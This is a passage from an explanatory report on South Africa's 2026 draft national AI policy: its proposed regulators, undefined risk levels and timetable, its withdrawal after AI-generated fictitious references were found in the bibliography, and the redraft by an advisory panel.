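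ICASA's role would grow the most. It would oversee the ethical use of AI in telecommunications and broadcasting, including systems that recommend content, manage networks and place advertisements. Licensees would have to assess the effects of their high-risk algorithms. ICASA would also help write technical standards, run sandboxes and learn to audit algorithms.

The bodies' duties overlap most on fairness. The Ethics Board would enforce it, the Regulatory Authority would audit systems for it, and the South African Human Rights Commission would address biases. ICASA would do all three for broadcasters and network operators. The draft gives certification to the Regulatory Authority in one chapter and to a new "independent oversight body" in another, and it is unclear whether these are the same body. The department would make AI policy, oversee compliance, coordinate the forum and settle disagreements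 between sectors.

### A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system

Suppose a public hospital uses a foreign company's AI system to read chest X-rays. The system misses a tumour, the radiologist accepts its reading, and the patient loses a year of treatment.

Under the draft, the hospital would have to tell the patient in plain language that AI was involved, and have a named official or entity to answer for the system. The patient could then go to the Ombudsperson, who hears challenges to "AI-driven decisions". But the draft does not define "AI-driven", so the hospital might reply that the radiologist made the decision. The word "solely" in section 71 of POPIA creates the same problem. Even if the Ombudsperson took the case, the patient could not know in advance whether redress meant money, an apology or a second scan.

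The patient could sue the hospital for compensation, but the hospital might blame the supplier. The Superfund is meant for disputes like this, but the department does not specify who decides whether liability is hard to determine, or whether the patient must lose in court first.

Other bodies would deal with the system itself. The Regulatory Authority could audit it and review its certificate. If the system missed tumours more often in one group of patients, the Ethics Board and the Human Rights Commission would also have grounds to act. The Information Regulator would be involved if the hospital or supplier had mishandled health data, which section 32 of POPIA covers. The Safety Institute could revise its guidelines for other hospitals.

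The draft gives no health regulator a role, although healthcare is one of the three critical sectors. The forum includes two financial regulators but none for health. The day before the draft's publication, TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) reported that the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority would handle AI in medical diagnostics and that there would be no new regulator. The gazetted text does not mention that authority, and it proposes a new regulator.

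### Risk levels without definitions

The department took its risk-based approach partly from the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses, places strict duties on a defined class of high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. The draft's timetable uses similar terms, referring to unacceptable, high, medium and low risk, with rules to follow for each.

The draft policy does not define any of these risk levels. For high risk, it only gives examples, which are spread over several chapters: credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare, systems that control water and electricity, emergency responses, and systems that make decisions about consumers. It also uses "high-stakes" and "critical" without explaining whether they mean the same thing. A company with a tool for screening job applicants could not tell from these examples which level the tool falls under.

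The draft also has no list of forbidden uses. Its timetable schedules rules for "unacceptable risks", but the draft has no equivalent of the European ban on software that reads employees' emotions. The nearest things to prohibitions are the measure on exploiting children and the general statement about constitutional rights.

Michalsons expected sector authorities to decide which uses are high-risk, in consultation with industry, perhaps following the European criteria. That would involve people who know the sector, but a hospital regulator and a bank regulator could set different thresholds for similar systems. The approach also doesn't work for general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector. The department acknowledges that some highly capable models "present unpredictable risks" and need their own thresholds, but leaves these to "further policy development".

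### Five options and a late timetable

The department marked five passages with the word "OPTION":

- regulation based on principles, which sets aims and leaves the method open, in place of detailed rules;
- "guardrails", or fixed boundaries within which organisations may use AI, because resources are limited and the future is uncertain;
- a "Just AI" approach, which would use AI governance to reduce inequality;
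- legislation in sectors where it is appropriate;
- a licence for anyone who deploys a high-risk application.

The first three are compatible, and each begins with "The policy advocates", so it is unclear in what sense they are optional. Licensing is harder to combine with a preference for principles, since an official who grants or refuses a licence needs fairly precise criteria. The passage on legislation divides AI into applications, models and infrastructure, and proposes starting with applications, where the effects on people's safety and rights are greatest. In the harmed patient's case, duties covering the hospital's tool would probably come before duties on the developer of the model behind it.

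According to Daily Maverick (2025), Sondlo, speaking for the policy, promised each sector a menu of governance options, which helps to explain the draft's format. Sondlo also ruled out legislation: "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy". By April 2026 legislation was an option again. In the draft's fifth chapter, the department compares putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, maximising economic growth and following global standards, and concludes that a combination of all four would be ideal. This conclusion avoids a trade-off that the department itself notes, that strict ethical rules may slow innovation and looser rules may let harms through.

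The three-year timetable, whose first year was already over at publication, runs as follows:

| Financial year | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | Finalise the policy; publish draft rules on unacceptable risks; start on guidelines |
| 2026/27 | Publish guidelines; put high-risk rules into effect; draft rules for medium and low risk; adopt sector strategies; start designing the new institutions and secure funding |
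| 2027/28 | Carry out everything else |

The order of the steps is a bigger problem than the dates, because high-risk rules would take effect in the same year that the department started to design the bodies meant to enforce them. Existing regulators would have to enforce the rules instead. Mawson (2026) reported in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* that the department's February presentation to Parliament scheduled the development of regulations and guidelines for 2027/28, a year later than the draft's date for the guidelines and the high-risk rules.

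### The defence of open-ended wording

In its explanatory note, the department acknowledges that many measures have "purposefully open-ended" wording, such as "establish guidelines/standards", because officials wanted industry and experts to help find the right definitions. It asked readers to treat the text as "a point of departure". In The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026), Malatsi said that a national policy cannot and should not regulate every application of AI, and that its purpose is to set principles for more detailed work in each sector.

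Some lawyers accepted the draft's open wording. Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy* (2026) treats the open questions as an opportunity for companies and advises them to submit concrete definitions of high-risk uses in their own sectors. Schutters objected to the wording because it delays firm decisions and leaves the policy legally ambiguous.

The defence is reasonable for technical terms. An official in Pretoria is unlikely to know which diagnostic tools are dangerous, and a premature definition could cover the wrong ones. But the department was inconsistent in its caution: it left the risk levels undefined, although everything else depends on them, yet committed itself to seven named institutions before knowing what rules they would enforce. Publishing provisional definitions for people to criticise and deciding on the institutions later would have been easier to defend.

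### Cost, overlap and uncertainty

The institutions drew the most criticism. TechCentral called the draft "a bureaucrat's dream" and pointed out that it had no budget for any of them, although the government struggles to fund existing bodies. Burger-Smidt predicted "overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability". ITWeb Brainstorm reported that experts from several industries objected to new regulatory bodies when the department was also giving the work to ICASA and others.

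By contrast, Kaveer Beharee, founder of Ubiquity AI, argued in comments to Schutters that existing regulators lack the staff and technical knowledge to enforce even POPIA, and called for an independent, well-funded AI regulator with the power to prosecute. Michalsons also thought new structures were necessary, because somebody has to be accountable for carrying out the policy. The department's partial answer on cost was that the Commission could house some of the other bodies.

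Both sides have a point, since expertise is scarce and spreading it over more bodies would worsen the shortage. One technical team that audits systems for every regulator would address much of Beharee's concern at a lower cost. The draft mentions "shared audit infrastructure" but does not develop the idea.

Businesses' main complaint is uncertainty. Burger-Smidt argued that companies are "in limbo" because the draft postpones the definitions of risk, whereas the European Act backs its categories with checks before sale, monitoring afterwards and penalties. Companies can prepare for strict rules more easily than for unknown ones. One counterargument is that the draft was not binding, so companies had time to influence the rules before facing any penalty.

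The data provisions contradict each other in ways that consultation alone would not fix. The department wants organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, but also wants a national effort to build large datasets for AI. Burger-Smidt noted that the department did not try to reconcile these aims. The department contradicts itself more seriously when it calls for "non-private" data to be a public good and, in the next sentence, applies the same term to "local personal data", which POPIA exists to protect.

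The draft better addresses the criticism from start-ups. Joshua Harvey, who heads the technology company Specno, told Schutters that government tenders shut out small AI firms and that modernisation without procurement reform is "just a document". The draft proposes legal exemptions that would let the state buy directly from start-ups and small businesses, but it does not explain how officials would prevent abuse of these exemptions.

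After the withdrawal, de Wet (2026) argued in *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy* that the country still had "nothing approaching a plan" and that this was worse than the fictitious references. Rachel Adams (2026), in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment*, distinguished a strategy, which sets priorities, from a policy, which defines rules, allocates authority and gives regulation a basis. This partly answers de Wet, because it means a policy can do its job without being a detailed plan. The April draft did allocate authority, but it often gave the same task to several bodies and left most of the rules for later.

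## The withdrawal over fictitious references and the redraft, April to December 2026

The public had until 10 June to comment on the draft policy, but within about two weeks attention had moved from its proposals to its reference list. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi listing six sources that it believed an AI tool had invented, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026). The next day the news site News24 published its own investigation, *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters checked all 67 references and concluded that at least six were fictitious, but could not establish the exact number.

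One entry credits A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh with an article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability". It gives a volume, an issue and page numbers in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* for 2022. The journal exists, so the reporters asked its managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, about the article. Griffiths replied that the journal had never published it, or anything else by an author named Burman, and called the reference "definitely an AI hallucination". The reporters gave four other examples:

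| Journal cited | Does the journal exist? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| *South African Journal of Philosophy* | Yes | Managing editor: never published |
| *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | Yes | Managing editor: not in any issue |
| *AI & Society* | Yes | Editor-in-chief could not find it; nor could reporters on Google Scholar |
| *Journal of African Law* | Yes | Not in the issue cited, and apparently not in any other journal |
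| *AI Policy Journal* | No evidence that it does | No such title in any major journal |

Four of the five fake articles in the table were attributed to real journals, but the fifth journal also appears to be invented. Later coverage disagrees on this point. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* states that the journals were real and only the articles were fake, while a senior lecturer in cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), writing in Stuff, correctly described both kinds of fabrication.

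Six out of 67 also understates the problem, because the list includes 28 public submissions on the 2024 framework, which are not research. At least 15% of the roughly 40 other entries were fictitious.

Language models produce such references because they predict what a citation should look like rather than looking one up. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that the tools always provide an answer and predict which sources would make a text look credible. Adams added that the tools are more likely to invent sources on subjects with little training data, including African policy.

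### From "minor discrepancies" to withdrawal

The department first played the matter down, telling News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. But on Sunday 26 April, Malatsi said in a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. He said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

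Malatsi could have corrected the list and kept the draft open for comment. TechCentral recalled that the consulting firm Deloitte had similarly republished a corrected version of a government report with invented references in Australia in 2025, and refunded part of its fee. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs also stood by its text that week, after News24 found more than 100 fake references in its revised white paper on citizenship and immigration. The department suspended two officials but, according to MyBroadband, argued that the body of the paper did not cite the sources and still reflected the government's position.

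The formal withdrawal took another seven weeks. Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced Cabinet's approval on 5 June. In SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), she said the policy was being withdrawn for a "rework" to ensure that it met its goals and set national standards on the ethical use of AI. She did not mention the fictitious references in the quoted remarks. Malatsi had signed the withdrawal notice on 4 June, and the Government Gazette published it on 12 June. Under the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the withdrawal took effect on publication, two days after the draft's official comment period ended.

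### How the checks failed

On 30 April the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, confirmed that two officials had been suspended as a precaution. The department did not name them, and Jordan-Dyani later stressed that suspension was not a finding of guilt.

The African National Congress (ANC), which shares power with Malatsi's party, demanded that the minister explain himself to Parliament and name the officials responsible for drafting and quality control. MyBroadband pointed out that the ANC's own ministers and President Ramaphosa had approved the draft in Cabinet. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* that Malatsi had already asked to appear before the communications committee. The hearing took place on 26 May.

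Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* has the fullest account. Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether fictitious references had therefore entered South Africa's policy from Chile, Jordan-Dyani did not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing. She also said that the suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time.

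The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because all five entries that News24 published are about Africa and four have South Africa in their titles. A Chilean document would be unlikely to cite so much work on South African AI law and ethics. An AI tool might have added the references while officials were translating or editing, but the department did not say so.

ITWeb reported that Members of Parliament found the presentation too brief and too focused on remedies, and feared that the department would use the two officials as scapegoats for a draft that had also passed through an impact assessment, the directors-general of every cluster and Cabinet. Malatsi accepted part of the criticism, saying that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". It had relied on staff to disclose their use of AI and could not detect undisclosed use. His own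 office had not checked each reference either.

At a government technology conference in September, he again discussed the episode and said his office had been "very, very robust in the feedback" from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). But that scrutiny did not extend to the sources, as he admitted in a remark quoted in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. His account fits what he told Parliament in May, and it is believable because ministers and senior officials read a draft for its proposals. In April, Nkosinathi Ndlovu of TechCentral had identified the underlying cause as nobody having a duty to check a policy's citations, although a junior official could do so in an afternoon.

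### Does the rest of the draft survive?

Some commentators thought the fabrications discredited the whole text. The Next Web argued that the entire bibliography was now suspect, and so was the analysis behind the proposals. It also doubted that a department unable to check its own sources could coordinate the regulation of AI systems. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University who helped News24 check the references, called it "regrettable but understandable" that doubts would spread to the whole document.

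Adams disagrees. She separates a policy's credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, from its legitimacy, which comes from the authority of the process and mandate behind it. She thinks the episode damaged only credibility. She considers much of the draft "very good", especially its attention to human rights, inequality and redress, and wanted the department to verify the sources, correct the text and republish it quickly. She has ties to the draft, since she took part in the consultations for years and colleagues at her research centre helped shape it.

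Malatsi has moved towards this position. In May he told MPs that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the fake references came to light. That is weak evidence of the draft's quality, because it had been public for only 15 days and lawyers had already criticised its overlapping institutions and missing definitions.

The Wits lecturer thought it was too early to choose between these views. The fictitious sources were in the reference list, but readers could not tell which parts of the policy relied on them. The lecturer wanted the department to disclose which tool its staff had used, who had used it and at what stage, and to review the draft section by section before starting on a revision. The director-general's statement in May answered only part of this. "Editing" with ChatGPT could mean correcting the grammar or rewriting whole passages, and in the second case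 the problem would go beyond the bibliography. (The lecturer's own article ends with a note disclosing that Claude, another AI model, had improved its readability.)

Others treated the withdrawal as a chance to write a better policy. The Academy of Science of South Africa, ASSAf (2026), said that the withdrawal "should not be viewed as a setback". Its AI committee had already found that the draft needed more conceptual clarity and coherence. It now asked the government to disclose its use of AI in policy-making, document its sources and methods, and submit the results to independent experts. DLA Piper was more tentative, adding "An Opportunity?" to the title of *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Ndlovu hoped for a policy based more on practical experience and less on theory. In December, Whitehead (2026) still argued for using the delay well in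 *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*.

The main argument against a long rewrite is that delay weakens the state's position in negotiations with technology companies. Adams, citing the lawyer Nathan-Ross Adams, noted that the government was negotiating with Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business over large AI investments, and that companies gain bargaining power for as long as the state has no settled terms. A policy would give the state's negotiators a common position, though it would not bind those companies.

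Even so, a quick correction would have been a poor result. Adams is right that false references do not make a proposal wrong, but correcting them would not have fixed the draft's undefined risk levels or overlapping institutions.

### Who is writing the redraft

The department is still responsible for drafting. In May Malatsi appointed a seven-member panel to advise it:

- Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at Wits, who chairs the panel;
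- Vukosi Marivate, who heads the University of Pretoria's AI institute;
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town;
- Heather Irvine, co-head of the technology practice at Bowmans;
- Tshepo Feela, a commissioner at the National Planning Commission;
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of cybersecurity at the state research council CSIR;
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate.

Two of them come from Research ICT Africa and Bowmans, whose staff criticised the 2024 framework. Judging by their listed posts, none represents a trade union or health body, although job losses and healthcare are among the policy's main concerns. MPs asked how the department had chosen the members and why it had not held a larger colloquium. Malatsi replied that he wanted a manageable group with a balance of skills, and that officials would still consult others. The members are unpaid and had to declare conflicts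 of interest. When MPs asked whether the panel showed that the government lacked the capacity to lead on AI policy, Malatsi agreed, saying, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

*Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes the panel's mandate. The panel is to assess the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence, identify sections to revise, expand or remove, recommend published sources to replace the fictitious ones, and answer specific questions from the minister. Finally, it is to review the new draft policy and an accompanying discussion document, and give an opinion on whether they reflect its advice. The mandate is wide enough for the panel to reconsider the choice of institutions, but the minister can reject its recommendations.

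When officials look for replacement sources, they may keep a claim and search for a publication that supports it. The reference would then be real, but they would still have reached the conclusion before finding the evidence. The panel can prevent this by starting with its first task, judging whether the evidence for each position is adequate.

Jordan-Dyani promised rules for the department on the responsible use of AI, with duties to disclose its use, validate its output and take responsibility for the result. She also wanted technical ways to verify AI use, so that the department would no longer depend on honest disclosure. The National School of Government, which trains civil servants, is working with the department on guidance for the rest of the state. These measures are sensible but less specific than Ndlovu's proposal that, before any document goes to Cabinet or the Gazette, someone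 confirm in writing that each source exists and supports the claim attached to it.

### The timetable slips

At the May hearing, the department said it planned for the panel to work through July and August and for officials to draft in August and September. Cabinet would consider the text in November and December, and the public could comment from January 2027. Malatsi still hoped to finish the policy by the end of the financial year on 31 March. This was optimistic, since another two-month comment period would have left a few weeks at most to revise the text and return to Cabinet.

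By September the target had moved, and Malatsi was promising only to put the new draft before Cabinet by the end of March, according to Schutters. In late October van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, confirmed the March target and reported that public comment would follow only after Cabinet's decision. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported an official's statement that the text would stay unpublished until then.

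| Step | Plan in May 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before Cabinet | November 2026 | By March 2027 |
| Public comment | January 2027 | After Cabinet's approval |
| Final policy | By 31 March 2027 | No earlier than the 2027/28 financial year, given the steps above |

It is unclear whether the team met its deadline of 30 November. In the week before the deadline, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act at the time, so its members had to discuss legislation without knowing whether the new policy would call for any.
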